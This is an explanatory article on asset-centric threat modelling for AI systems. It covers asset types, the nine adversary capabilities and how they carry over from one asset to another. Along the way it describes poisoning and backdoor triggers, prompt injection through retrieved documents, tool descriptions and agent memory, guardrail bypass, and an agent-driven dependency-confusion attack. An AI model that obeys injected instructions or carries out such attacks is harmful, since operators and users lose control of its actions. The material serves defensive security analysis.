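# Asset-centric threat modelling for AI systems: enumerating what an adversary can do to data, models and inference inputs

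## Threat models and the stages of an AI system

Asset-centric threat modelling is a method of security analysis in which analysts list the things in a system worth protecting, then work out what an attacker could do to each. In an AI system, these include the training data, the model itself and the inputs people send to it. An attacker who reaches one can often affect the others.

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they could target, how they might do it and what would hinder them. The *threat modeling* entry in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the practice as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a "logical entity", which can be anything from a piece of data to a whole environment. *Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018), a survey for the US Department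 of Homeland Security, lists uses for threat models in risk management, war games, the comparison of security products, the design and testing of systems, and the daily work of staff who watch a network for intruders.

The basic terms of threat modelling can be applied to a village pharmacy that keeps controlled medicines in a locked cabinet and the cabinet key in a drawer behind the counter. The medicines are an asset, meaning something that needs protection. The key is also an asset, but only because it opens the cabinet. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), the fullest account of the asset-centric method for AI, counts as assets both the things that are valuable in themselves and the things that guard or lead to them. The drawer has no lock and the counter is unattended at lunchtime, which is a vulnerability, a weakness that someone could exploit. An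 adversary is a person, group or program that tries to make the system fail, leak or misbehave, in this case a customer who wants the medicines. The attack is what the customer does, which is to take the key at lunchtime and open the cabinet. A mitigation is a measure that makes the attack harder or limits the damage, such as the pharmacist wearing the key on a chain instead of leaving it in the unlocked drawer.

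The pharmacy also keeps prescription records on a computer. A stranger who reads them breaches their confidentiality, someone who changes a dose breaches their integrity, and someone who crashes the computer breaches their availability. Security engineers sort most harms under these three headings, often shortened to CIA. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* entry, using NIST's wording, defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, notes that researchers who study these attacks tend to use "privacy" instead of "confidentiality".

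STRIDE, a longer checklist from Microsoft, stands for spoofing (posing as another user), tampering with data, repudiation (deleting the trace of an action in order to deny it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining an administrator's powers). *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) pairs each threat with the property it violates. Tampering, disclosure and denial of service violate integrity, confidentiality and availability respectively; spoofing, repudiation and elevation of privilege violate authenticity, non-repudiation and authorisation. The paper then redefines these properties for machine learning. Availability requires a model to give useful answers, clearly distinguishable from random noise, so a model that replies promptly with nonsense does not count as available. Integrity requires that no unauthorised party change the information in the system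 or add to it. The restriction on adding information is important for AI because many systems routinely take in data from strangers.

### Collecting data, training, deployment

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote, and the programmer changes its behaviour by editing those rules. A machine-learning model is instead produced by a training algorithm, which adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. If a spam filter keeps letting fake invoices through, the developer cannot simply correct the parameter for invoices, because there seldom is one. The usual remedy is to collect more fake invoices, label them as spam and train the model again.

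Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues argue that an adversary can change a model the way its developers do, by changing the things from which it is derived. These are chiefly the data, but also the training algorithm, its settings (called hyperparameters) and the tests used to decide when to stop training. Someone who can overwrite the stored parameters can also alter the model directly, so the data is the main way to change a model's behaviour, but not the only one.

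Building and running an AI system involves three stages: data collection, training and deployment. During data collection, people and software gather raw material, filter and label it, convert it into a form the algorithm can use, check it for gaps and bias, and store it. During training, the algorithm uses the data to set the model's parameters, and developers test the result, usually over many rounds. During deployment, the model runs on a server or a device and turns inputs into outputs, a step called inference. Other software monitors the model's performance and may save some of the inputs for later training, so the stages can form a loop in which a user's message becomes a training example.

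Vassilev and colleagues use only two stages, training and deployment, while *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) separates data management, learning, tuning, deployment and maintenance. The division into three is useful because each stage needs different access to the dataset and the parameters. Software that collects data has to write to the dataset. Training needs only to read the dataset, but it must write the parameters. A deployed model needs only to read its parameters. The dataset is normally absent at this stage, though traces of it survive in the parameters and an outsider can sometimes infer them from the model's behaviour. Knowing these patterns, a team can remove access that a stage does not need, for instance by making the dataset read-only during training.

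Keeping collection separate also draws attention to events long before training. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's early guidance on the subject, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told security reviewers to include training data stores in their threat models and to assume that an adversary had compromised both the data and its provider. In one of their examples, a company copies oil-futures data from a well-known and trusted website. An intruder breaks into the website and alters the figures, so the company's model learns from false data even though the company's own computers are untouched.

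### The attacks by name

The definitions here of attacks common in the literature mostly follow the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues. Poisoning is interference with a model during training, for example by inserting malicious examples into the data. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that makes the model behave as the adversary chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In an image, the trigger might be a small square of white pixels.

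Other attacks begin once the model is in use. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input so that the trained model misjudges it, often with changes too slight for a person to notice. Prompt injection exploits the way applications built on a language model combine untrusted text and the developer's instructions in a single prompt. The untrusted text need not come from the user. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, so an adversary who can plant a document in the store may be able to inject instructions.

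In two further attacks, the adversary tries to learn confidential information. In model extraction, the adversary recovers details of a model's architecture or parameters, often using only queries to the model. In membership inference, the adversary determines whether a given record was in the training data. This is serious if all the records came from one clinic's patients, because membership then reveals that a person was a patient there.

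Backdoor attacks, unlike the others, span more than one stage. Vassilev and colleagues describe them as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time, although they mention that an adversary can also plant a backdoor through the training algorithm's source code. Different companies may control the data and the inputs, so anyone assessing whether a product is vulnerable has to examine both.

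### Two directions of analysis

One way to model threats is to start from the attack. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, drawn from real incidents, security exercises and academic research. In what Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call top-down analysis, a defender picks an attack from ATLAS, breaks it into steps, from the first reconnaissance to the final impact, and searches the product for vulnerabilities that would permit each step. If the adversary could complete every step, the attack is in scope for the product. The analysis is called top-down because the defender maps the attack down onto the design. The defender repeats the search for each new attack.

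Bottom-up analysis starts from the product's vulnerabilities. The defender goes through them once and records how far an adversary could read, change, add to or block access to each asset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the complete record the adversary footprint. They describe each known attack separately, by the access it needs, and then compare it with the footprint.

For the spam filter, the record might have three lines: outsiders can add messages to the training data, because the company trains on whatever its users mark as spam or not spam; outsiders can send the filter any message; and no outsider can read the filter's parameters. An attack is in scope if an adversary could obtain what it needs, regardless of how likely anyone is to try it. A backdoor attack is in scope because it needs a way to add training examples and a way to put the trigger into a message. Evasion by trial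 and error is also in scope, but evasion that calculates its changes from the parameters is not. When researchers publish a new attack, the company compares it with the same three lines, provided they are still true.

Checking forty attacks takes forty searches of the product in one direction, but only one search and forty comparisons in the other. The second approach should in principle take less work, but it depends on a complete record. If the defender overlooks the "not spam" button, the results will omit every attack that depends on it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues do not time the two approaches against each other. They base their case on how companies now build AI systems, and in particular on three difficulties that this creates for the defender.

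Data collection, validation, training and deployment may each run on separate infrastructure, with its own hardware and software, and the people who train a model seldom run the servers. A top-down analyst needs to understand all of these settings well enough to find the weak points in each. In bottom-up work, each team can describe its own part in a shared vocabulary. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a hardware engineer who finds that an induced fault would let an adversary briefly alter a model's parameters while it is running. The engineer may know nothing about evasion, but only needs to record the access that the fault provides. Comparing that access with known attacks then shows the connection to evasion.

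Vulnerabilities also combine. A conventional flaw in a web application might let an intruder alter text on its way to a language model, allowing prompt injection. Each flaw may look minor to the team that finds it, and the team that could see its importance may work in another department or firm. A single record of the findings from every stage at least shows related flaws together.

The hardest problem is that much of the system comes from outside suppliers. Few companies build a model from nothing; they download a dataset or a pre-trained model, and its maker usually keeps the production process private, so a top-down analyst cannot trace the steps of an attack through it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose that when a component enters the system, the defender write down an assumption about what an adversary could already have done to it. The defender would justify the assumption from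 records of the component's origin, the maker's reputation or other people's scrutiny of the component. These written assumptions are useful because other teams can reuse and challenge them, but the production process remains hidden, and a generous assumption about a famous supplier can be wrong. Marshall and colleagues took a harsher view and assumed from the start that the provider was compromised.

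The two directions are also less distinct than their names imply, because people can use a catalogue of attacks in different ways. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) loaded ATLAS and two similar catalogues into software that looks up threats by asset, which is close to the bottom-up use. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues themselves recommend combining the two directions, and suggest that ATLAS entries could also list the access each attack requires.

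Asset-centric threat modelling predates its application to AI. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a NIST draft, built an analysis around selected data within a system. Its application to machine learning begins with STRIDE-AI, which Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani presented at a conference in 2021 and published in extended form in 2022. Jan von der Assen and colleagues at the University of Zurich and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus followed with ThreatFinderAI in March 2024, and the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid with their method in May 2025. The most recent method, *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, May 2026), is for AI agents, meaning models that can operate other software.

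## What counts as a critical asset in an AI system

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues define an asset as "a valuable object which requires protection". Some assets, like the medicines in a pharmacy, are valuable in themselves. Others, like the key to the medicine cabinet, matter only because they protect another asset or could help an attacker reach it.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a store of encrypted personal data and the cryptographic key that decrypts it. A thief needs both to read the data. A thief who cannot copy the key may still be able to reconstruct it from side channels, which are unintended traces of a computation, such as the time it takes. They leave aside the other assets an intruder would need to enter the system and carry the data out, such as an administrator's password, but a complete list would include them.

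An asset can be valuable both in itself and as a means to another attack. A model's parameters may have cost millions to produce, so a rival would gain by stealing them. Someone who can read them can also calculate an evasive input instead of finding one by trial and error.

### The eight types

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues sort the assets of an AI system into eight types. The invented examples below use the spam filter from the previous section.

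| Asset type | What it includes | Example in a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Everything the model processes when in use | An incoming email |
| Outputs | The model's responses, including error messages and requests to other software | The verdict "spam" |
| Output details or explanations | Additional information about why the model gave an output | A confidence score of 0.97 |
| Dataset | Raw and encoded data, labels, and records of where the data came from | Two million emails, with the labels that users gave them |
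| Model parameters | Weights, activations and updates | The file of numbers that training produced |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | Rules for judging the data or the model | A limit of one blocked legitimate email in a thousand |
| Validation or monitoring results | What the tests and the monitoring found | A report that the filter misses most fake invoices in Portuguese |
| Hyperparameters | Settings for the model's design, data processing and training | A setting that makes the filter read only the first 500 words |

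Output details, such as confidence scores, are a separate asset from outputs because many attacks depend on these details. A spammer who sees only the verdict learns nothing from a change if the message is still marked "spam", but if the confidence score falls from 0.97 to 0.91, the spammer knows that the change helped. Among the parameters, weights are the numbers the model learns in training, activations are the intermediate values it computes while handling an input, and updates are the changes that training makes to the weights. Updates need their own protection in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a central server.

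The last three types are easy to forget because they tend to sit in configuration files, dashboards and reports. An outside firm may hold some of them, since companies increasingly leave validation to specialists. But a spammer can use them almost as instructions. The test report shows that a fake invoice is more likely to get through if it is written in Portuguese. The 500-word setting means that 500 harmless words at the top will hide whatever follows. The criteria help with poisoning. A business that wants the filter to block a rival's newsletters can mark them as spam, and if it knows the limit on blocked legitimate email, it can judge how far to go before the retrained filter fails its test.

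An adversary can also gain by altering these assets. Software that checks a dataset normally reads the data without writing anything back, so an intruder in that software cannot change the dataset directly. By changing the criteria or the results, however, the intruder can lead developers to discard good examples or keep bad ones. Developers also choose hyperparameters partly on the basis of test results, so false results can lead them to poor settings. (The examples that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues print under "criteria" merely repeat those for inputs, apparently by mistake. Elsewhere they mention thresholds for data quality and rules for stopping training early.)

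### Components, dependencies and relationships

A component is a part of an asset that an analyst can examine separately. For example, the input to a chatbot may consist of the user's question, the earlier conversation, passages from a document store, and descriptions of the tools it can use. These come from different places, so different people can tamper with them. Analysts studying a particular product treat each component as a separate asset. However, they describe attacks using only the eight asset types, because components vary between products and a description tied to one company's components would be of little use to another.

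An asset depends on any asset it derives from. A model's parameters depend on its training dataset, its outputs depend on its inputs and parameters, and the choice of hyperparameters depends on the validation results.

A relationship connects two models or agents. In the simplest case, the output of one becomes the input of the other. In many RAG systems, an embedding model turns the user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which the software uses to find relevant documents for the language model. The language model's answer may then pass to a guardrail, a filter that blocks unwanted content and is often a model itself.

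An adversary who gains access to an asset usually also gains some weaker influence over anything that depends on it or receives its output. Recording these links lets the people who train a model work out how a weakness in the dataset affects them. The next section describes how an adversary's influence spreads along these links.

### What makes an asset critical

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the dataset the most critical asset of any AI system because the system's behaviour comes from data. This claim is too general, and they give no test of criticality. A company that trains on public photographs loses nothing if a stranger views them, but it may lose a great deal if a stranger alters them. A company that rents access to someone else's model may have no training dataset.

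In Van hamme and colleagues' MATRA, an analyst lists the assets from a diagram of the system's data flows. The system's owners then rate how badly the business would suffer if a given adversary compromised each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. "Low" means limited damage and a quick recovery, "moderate" means noticeable losses that take effort to repair, and "high" means major disruption or loss from which recovery is slow or impossible.

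The case study concerns a developer who runs a booking website alone and uses OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to answer customers' emails and query the company's database. The study lists seven assets: the credentials for outside services, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the agent's conversation history and memory, the agent software, the database, and the website's users. Against an adversary, the database rates high on all three properties, while the credentials rate high only for confidentiality and the memory rates moderate only for integrity. These ratings show what kind of protection each asset needs, but they are less useful for deciding what to protect first, since eight of the nine harmful scenarios in the study rate high. In MATRA, that ranking depends largely on separate estimates of likelihood.

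Owners can overlook things. The study marks the confidentiality of the agent's conversation history as not applicable, although the developer asks the agent about individual customers, whose details would presumably remain in the history. The seven assets also don't include the language model, which the developer rents from Anthropic, or any test results. An analyst working from the eight types would at least have had to ask about these and write down an assumption about the model's supplier. But the eight types would not have led the analyst to the website's users, who are on MATRA's list because an intruder could use the agent's trusted channel to trick them into giving up their passwords.

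The owners' ratings also work better for assets that are valuable in themselves than for assets that mainly help an attacker do further harm. The spam filter's owner might well rate disclosure of the report on Portuguese invoices "low", because the leak does no harm until the wave of Portuguese spam arrives. A defender therefore needs to consider both the direct harm from losing an asset and what the loss would let an attacker do next. An encryption key is as critical as the data it protects, unless other barriers keep a thief from reaching that data.

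### Longer lists and official inventories

Other lists are much longer. ThreatFinderAI, the software that von der Assen and colleagues built, has 72 symbols, one for each asset in a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The assets fall into categories such as data, models, procedures, actors and infrastructure. The user draws the system with these symbols, and the software then searches for threats.

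The eight types cover data and models but not procedures, people or machines. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat the procedures and equipment of AI development mainly as places where an adversary can get at an asset. Under their approach, a firm that labels a company's data would be a route to the dataset and would not need its own entry. ENISA's more detailed list of 72 kinds of asset gives an inexperienced analyst more reminders. Its length matters little when software does the searching, but an analyst working by hand would find it hard to manage.

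Official guidance now calls for such a list. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires developers, system operators and data custodians (those who control permissions for the data) to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and the connections between them. They must also track their assets, authenticate them and manage versions. Developers must give proportionate protection to training data or model weights that could be confidential. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) based a European standard on the code, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which contains the same duties in almost the same words. ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it.

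Neither document defines "asset". In a May 2025 guide, ETSI suggests that the inventory cover datasets, models, software dependencies, hardware and system configurations. For a chatbot, it adds the versions customised for different uses, the interfaces to other software, and the components that retrieve documents. This list consists mostly of things that an organisation keeps, and it omits the inputs and outputs that pass through a model, its confidence scores, its test criteria and its test results. A company could follow all of these suggestions and record perhaps three of the eight types.

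The omission of test results matters because the UK government and ETSI both recommend that developers share their test findings with the companies that operate the system, which need them for their own testing. Sharing also means that more organisations hold a document that would help an attacker, and a company is unlikely to protect a document it has not listed as an asset.

### Hard cases and new types

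Adding types to the list takes extra work and can also hide real attacks, because comparing a product's record with known attacks works only if both use the same types. Suppose one team records an agent's memory under a new type called "memory", while the library of attacks describes the poisoning of a dataset. The comparison finds no match and misses a real attack. It therefore makes sense to add a type only for something that a known attack requires and no existing type can describe.

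Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list documents in a RAG system under both datasets and inputs. A document is part of a dataset while it is in the store, and when the software copies a passage into the prompt, the copy is part of an input. The two existing types therefore cover the document, and it doesn't need a new one. The analyst should record both, since an employee who can edit the store and an intruder who can alter text on its way to the model have different kinds of access. An analyst who recorded only the dataset could miss prompt injection, which requires a way to add text to the input.

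The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is harder to classify. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count it as a component of the input, which is literally true, because the model reads it together with the user's message. The UK government and ETSI group it with the model's configuration and recommend logging every change to it, which puts it closer to a hyperparameter. Either classification can work if the system prompt has its own entry. If it is listed only under "inputs", the statement that any outsider can write an input will seem to mean that any outsider can rewrite the developer's instructions.

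An agent's long-term memory works much like a document store, except that the agent adds to it. The agent can save something it reads in one session as a note, which can then become part of the input to a later session. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, puts memory and knowledge in their own category because a false entry can keep affecting tasks after the original attack is over. If several agents share a memory, the entry can also reach agents that had no contact with the attacker. An analyst can use the eight types to describe this as an output that enters a dataset and returns as an input, but only if they record the whole loop.

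Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues treat the guardrail as a separate asset in a case study, where they list the "ability to bypass prompt filtering mechanisms" as one requirement of a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to break its own rules). That phrase describes a successful attack on the guardrail but doesn't identify the access the attack needs. If the guardrail is a model, it has its own inputs, outputs, parameters and settings, and the analyst can ask what access the attack needs to each. The guardrail is a stepping-stone asset that the existing types already cover.

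An agent's credentials (the passwords and keys it uses to access other systems) and its shell (a program that carries out typed commands) call for assets beyond the eight types. An agent's request to run a command is an output, but the shell that runs it fits none of the eight. In another case study by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, an agent writes and builds Rust programs. The attacker publishes a malicious package under the same name as one of the company's internal packages, then prompts the agent to include the package without specifying the company's private source. The build tool downloads the attacker's version from a public registry, and the malicious code runs inside the project. The attack requires a way to edit the project's list of packages, a way to start a build, and knowledge of the internal package names. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe it by adding the project's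 code, the execution environment and the credentials to their assets, without revising the list of eight.

Baek and colleagues' categories for agents include actions and tools, infrastructure, the supply chain, the agent's goal and state, and reasoning and planning. Tools and infrastructure translate easily into things an adversary could read, change or block, but reasoning and planning is harder to translate because it is an activity. For an agent, two additional asset types might be enough, one for credentials and permissions and one for the environment in which commands run. Security teams often have lists of both already, and the UK government and ETSI separately require that an AI system hold only the permissions it needs on other systems. Van hamme and colleagues argue that the damage from a prompt injection ultimately depends on the tools and permissions available to the agent. Without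 the two additional types, a defender could record that an outsider can inject instructions into the agent, but not that the agent could carry them out on the company's database.

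## The nine capabilities an adversary can have over an asset

After listing a system's assets, an analyst has to record what an adversary could do to each one. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are too broad for this. An intruder who can rewrite the spam filter's entire training dataset and a customer who can add one message to it by clicking a button would both be recorded under "integrity". Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore split confidentiality into four capabilities and integrity into four, and keep availability as one. Each capability is a specific degree of visibility or control that an adversary has, or could gain, over one asset.

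| Capability | What the adversary can do | Example in a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read all of the asset | An intruder copies the file of parameters |
| Partially inspect | Read part of the asset | A labelling contractor sees a tenth of the training emails |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer the asset's properties from its use or effects | A spammer sends test messages and works out from the verdicts how the filter weighs certain words |
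| Monitor | Observe whether and how often the asset is in use, without learning what it contains | Someone on the same server notices each time the filter runs |
| Make arbitrary changes | Alter the asset without constraint | An intruder with an administrator's password rewrites the parameters |
| Make limited changes | Alter only part of the asset, or alter it only within constraints | A contractor mislabels a few emails, too few for the quality check to catch |
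| Influence | Affect the asset indirectly, usually by changing another asset on which it depends | Someone who alters the training emails changes the parameters that training produces |
| Contribute | Add data without being able to read or change the rest | A user marks a message "not spam" and the company trains on it |
| Withhold | Prevent access to the asset | An attacker floods the filter with messages until it stops answering |

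One person can hold different capabilities over different assets. A spammer with an ordinary account can contribute to the training data, influence the parameters and inspect the verdicts on their own messages.

An adversary can sometimes use a weak capability to gain a strong one. In model fingerprinting, the adversary indirectly inspects a model's architecture by timing its responses. The timings are of little use until the adversary matches them to a particular design, which in effect lets them inspect the architecture. Programmers can prevent this by making the running time independent of the details they want to hide.

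"Influence" describes how an adversary reaches an asset, regardless of the size of the effect. An adversary who replaces all the training emails has only influence over the filter's parameters, but could still determine most of what the filter does.

### Adding without reading

A customer who marks a message "not spam" can add to the spam filter's training data, but cannot open the dataset or edit anyone else's message. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this ability "contribute" and describe it as "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI". It is enough for prompt injection and for some poisoning and backdoor attacks. An analyst who could record only read or write access might put "no access" and miss the backdoor attack that the "not spam" button allows, or put "write access" and wrongly suggest that any customer could delete the company's training data.

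The idea dates from the 1970s, when D. Elliott Bell and Leonard La Padula developed a mathematical model of computer security based on military classifications such as "secret" and "top secret". Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, lists "append" as a form of access alongside read, write and execute. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, explains that the model defines these four forms in terms of two basic actions, observing an object and altering it. Write access permits both, read only observation, append only alteration, and execute neither.

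Bell and La Padula wanted to stop secrets from leaking to people with lower clearance. Their rules let someone working at the "secret" level append to a top-secret file, because the addition revealed nothing to that person. In an AI system, such an addition can be an attack. For example, when one customer marks a message, that can change a filter that every customer uses.

Earlier machine learning research also separated adding from editing. In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) distinguished injecting new training examples from modifying existing ones. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) defined data injection as adding to the training set without access to the existing data or the learning algorithm, which is almost exactly what "contribute" means for a dataset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues extend the idea to other assets, including prompts. For instance,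 the maker of a software tool can hide instructions in the tool's description, and an AI application will copy them into a prompt next to a question that the toolmaker never sees.

### How long a change lasts and whether anyone sees it

For any ability to change an asset, it is worth recording whether the change is permanent or transient and whether anyone is likely to notice it. A permanent change stays in the stored asset and affects every later use, while a transient change lasts only for the use in progress.

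Training software often modifies examples as it loads them, for instance by cropping or rotating images, to give the model more variety. This is called data augmentation. An intruder in the augmentation software can tamper with images on their way to the training algorithm while leaving the stored dataset unchanged. Checking the stored files would not reveal the tampering, and restoring them from a backup would not undo its effect on the model's parameters. A transient change to one asset can therefore cause a permanent change in another.

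The chance of discovery limits what an adversary can do. If people look at each image while labelling it, the adversary can only make changes that the labellers will not notice. Developers seldom save or review augmented images, because every pass through the dataset produces a new set and keeping them all would take a lot of storage. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore class tampering before labelling as "make limited changes" and tampering during augmentation as "make arbitrary changes".

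As a result, "make limited changes" covers very different adversaries. One might be able to change a hundred emails in any way, while another might be able to change all two million but only in ways that a reviewer would miss. An analyst can keep them apart by writing down the reason for the limit. This also helps the analyst notice when the limit no longer applies. If the company stops reviewing its emails, for example, the second adversary can make arbitrary changes.

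### Which capabilities imply others

An adversary who can read a whole dataset can also read part of it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call these weaker capabilities "implied", and their grid shows which ones a defender should assume whenever a vulnerability provides a stronger capability.

| Capability that a vulnerability provides | Capabilities it implies |
|---|---|
| Make arbitrary changes | Inspect, make limited changes, partially inspect, influence, indirectly inspect, contribute, and withhold (by deleting the asset) |
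| Inspect | Partially inspect, indirectly inspect |
| Make limited changes | Partially inspect, influence, indirectly inspect, contribute |
| Partially inspect | Indirectly inspect |
| Influence | Indirectly inspect |
| Contribute | Influence and indirectly inspect, but only for the adversary's own data |
| Indirectly inspect | None |
| Withhold | None |
| Monitor | None |

The entry for "contribute" applies only to the asset that receives the data. A spammer who adds ten messages to the dataset knows and controls only those ten. But the filter's parameters depend on the whole dataset, so the ten messages can affect how the filter treats everyone's email.

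This relation is a partial order, meaning that it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. "Inspect" and "make limited changes" are an unranked pair. An auditor who can read every training email but edit none can do something the mislabelling contractor can't, and vice versa. The nine capabilities form 36 pairs, of which the grid ranks 17, three with a qualification.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also describe the rows of their grid as ordered from strongest to weakest, with "inspect" second and "make limited changes" third. Using that order as a ranking would be a mistake, because an analyst might then conclude that the auditor could carry out an attack that requires editing the data.

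Some of the implications are doubtful, above all the rule that an adversary who can write to an asset can also read it. Suppose an intruder steals a password that permits uploads to the company's storage but not downloads. The intruder can replace the training file with another of the same name, and so completely control what the filter learns, without ever seeing the original emails. Database engineers call this a blind write. Hardware faults are another counterexample. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped single bits in a graphics processor's memory and cut the accuracy of image classifiers by 56 to 80 per cent, without needing to read the parameters.

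None of the nine capabilities is a good fit for a blind write, in which an adversary can alter an asset but not read it. "Make arbitrary changes" includes the ability to read, and "contribute" excludes changes to the existing data. In Bell and La Padula's model, the adversary would have append access, which covers any alteration without observation.

The rule that influence implies indirect inspection can also fail. An adversary might poison a model that runs only inside a company, never see its outputs, and learn nothing about the model.

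Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say they made the rules conservative on purpose. The defender first assumes that the adversary has every implied capability, then removes any that the facts rule out. For the stolen upload password, the grid would first list the intruder as able to read the customers' emails, and an engineer who knew how the storage worked could cross that out. Wrongly assuming a capability wastes some time, but overlooking one could mean missing an attack. The assumption that writing allows reading is also more plausible than it looks, because attackers can use memory faults to leak data as well as to corrupt it.

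The grid's implications are not uniformly cautious. "Make limited changes" does not imply "withhold", although one flipped bit can leave a model nearly useless. Mauri and Damiani might well call such a model unavailable, since they require an available model to give useful answers. No capability implies "monitor" either. That makes sense for a thief with a copy of the parameters, who cannot tell how often the company uses the original, but less sense for someone who infers a model's design by timing it, since that person has to observe the model in use. A careful analyst would check both cases separately.

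All these implications apply to what a vulnerability gives an adversary. When analysts describe what an attack needs, they list only the weakest sufficient capability.

### How capabilities pass from one asset to another

The grid compares capabilities over a single asset. A capability can also pass, usually in a weaker form, from a component to the whole asset, from an asset to anything that depends on it, or from one model to the next.

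Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use a dataset D, made from two sources, D₁ and D₂, to illustrate how an adversary's capabilities over a component carry over to the whole asset. In a spam-filter version, D₁ is a public email archive that the adversary runs, and D₂ is a collection that the company's staff assembled. People check the emails as they label them, so anything the adversary does to D₁ has to look plausible.

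The adversary can therefore make limited changes to D₁ and has no capability over D₂. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say that the adversary can contribute to the combined dataset D, because malicious emails enter through D₁, even though the adversary never sees D₂. The trusted half does not protect the dataset by itself. Training uses both halves, so the adversary can also influence the filter's parameters.

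Elsewhere in the same paper, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply a different rule, under which arbitrary changes to some of the raw data become limited changes to the whole dataset. The right answer depends on how the company uses the source. If the adversary only supplies new emails, "contribute" is accurate. But if the company downloads the archive again before each round of training, the adversary can alter emails that were already in the dataset, which is a limited change to D. When in doubt, the analyst should record "make limited changes", because it implies "contribute".

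The next kind of step follows a dependency. An adversary who can "make arbitrary changes" to a training dataset gains "influence" over the model, and one who can do the same to an input gains "influence" over the output. Visibility can pass in the opposite direction, from the derived asset back to its source. Someone who studies a model's answers can indirectly inspect a training dataset stored elsewhere, and a customer who sends a model many questions and reads the answers can indirectly inspect its parameters.

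The last kind of step is from one model to another. In a RAG system, an adversary who can rewrite the user's question before it reaches the embedding model chooses the words but cannot directly set the numbers the model produces. "Make arbitrary changes" over the question therefore becomes "influence" over the numbers and over whatever the language model receives as a result. When one model's output goes unchanged into another, the adversary's capability does not weaken, so an adversary who could dictate a chatbot's exact answer would also dictate the input to the guardrail that judges it.

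A weaker capability can do as much harm as a stronger one. An adversary who can only add one sentence to an agent's prompt cannot read the prompt or remove anything from it, but that sentence may be enough to redirect the agent.

Withholding one asset can also give an adversary a different capability over the assets that depend on it. Papernot and colleagues note that a model may fail when some features of its input are missing, so an adversary can subvert a system by blocking access to them. If the spam filter looks up each sender's reputation on another server, a spammer who knocks out that server forces the filter to judge the text alone. The spammer has withheld one component of the input, made a limited change to the input as a whole, and influenced the verdict.

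### NIST's categories

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, describes attackers' capabilities differently. It lists six for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and four for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Three appear on both lists, so there are seven in all.

They treat the attacker's knowledge separately. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

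| Category in NIST's taxonomy | AI type | Nearest equivalent among the nine capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Both | Contribute or make limited changes to the dataset |
| Model control | Both | Make limited or arbitrary changes to the parameters; in federated learning, contribute updates |
| Query access | Both | Make arbitrary changes to one's own inputs; inspect the resulting outputs and sometimes their details |
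| Testing data control | Predictive | Make limited changes to inputs |
| Label limit | Predictive | No ability to change the labels, which are a component of the dataset |
| Source code control | Predictive | No direct equivalent; usually influence over the parameters |
| Resource control | Generative | Contribute or make limited changes to stored documents; contribute to inputs |
| White-box knowledge | Both | Inspect the dataset, parameters and hyperparameters |
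| Gray-box knowledge | Both | Inspect or partially inspect some of these |
| Black-box knowledge | Both | None of these; query access may still allow indirect inspection |

The taxonomy uses researchers' terms, so a defender can often match a new paper to them quickly, but they are too coarse for recording a product's weaknesses. "Training data control" covers both inserting and modifying examples, so the customer with the "not spam" button and the intruder in the storage system would have the same entry. No category covers an adversary who can see only when a model is in use, and none mentions validation criteria or results. A spammer who had stolen the test report on Portuguese invoices would be classed as a gray-box attacker, as would someone who had stolen the whole model but not its training data.

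The taxonomy classifies availability as something an attacker wants to destroy, not as a capability. That works when the outage is the purpose of the attack. It is less helpful for the spammer who blocks the reputation server to get a message through, because the outage is only a means to that end.

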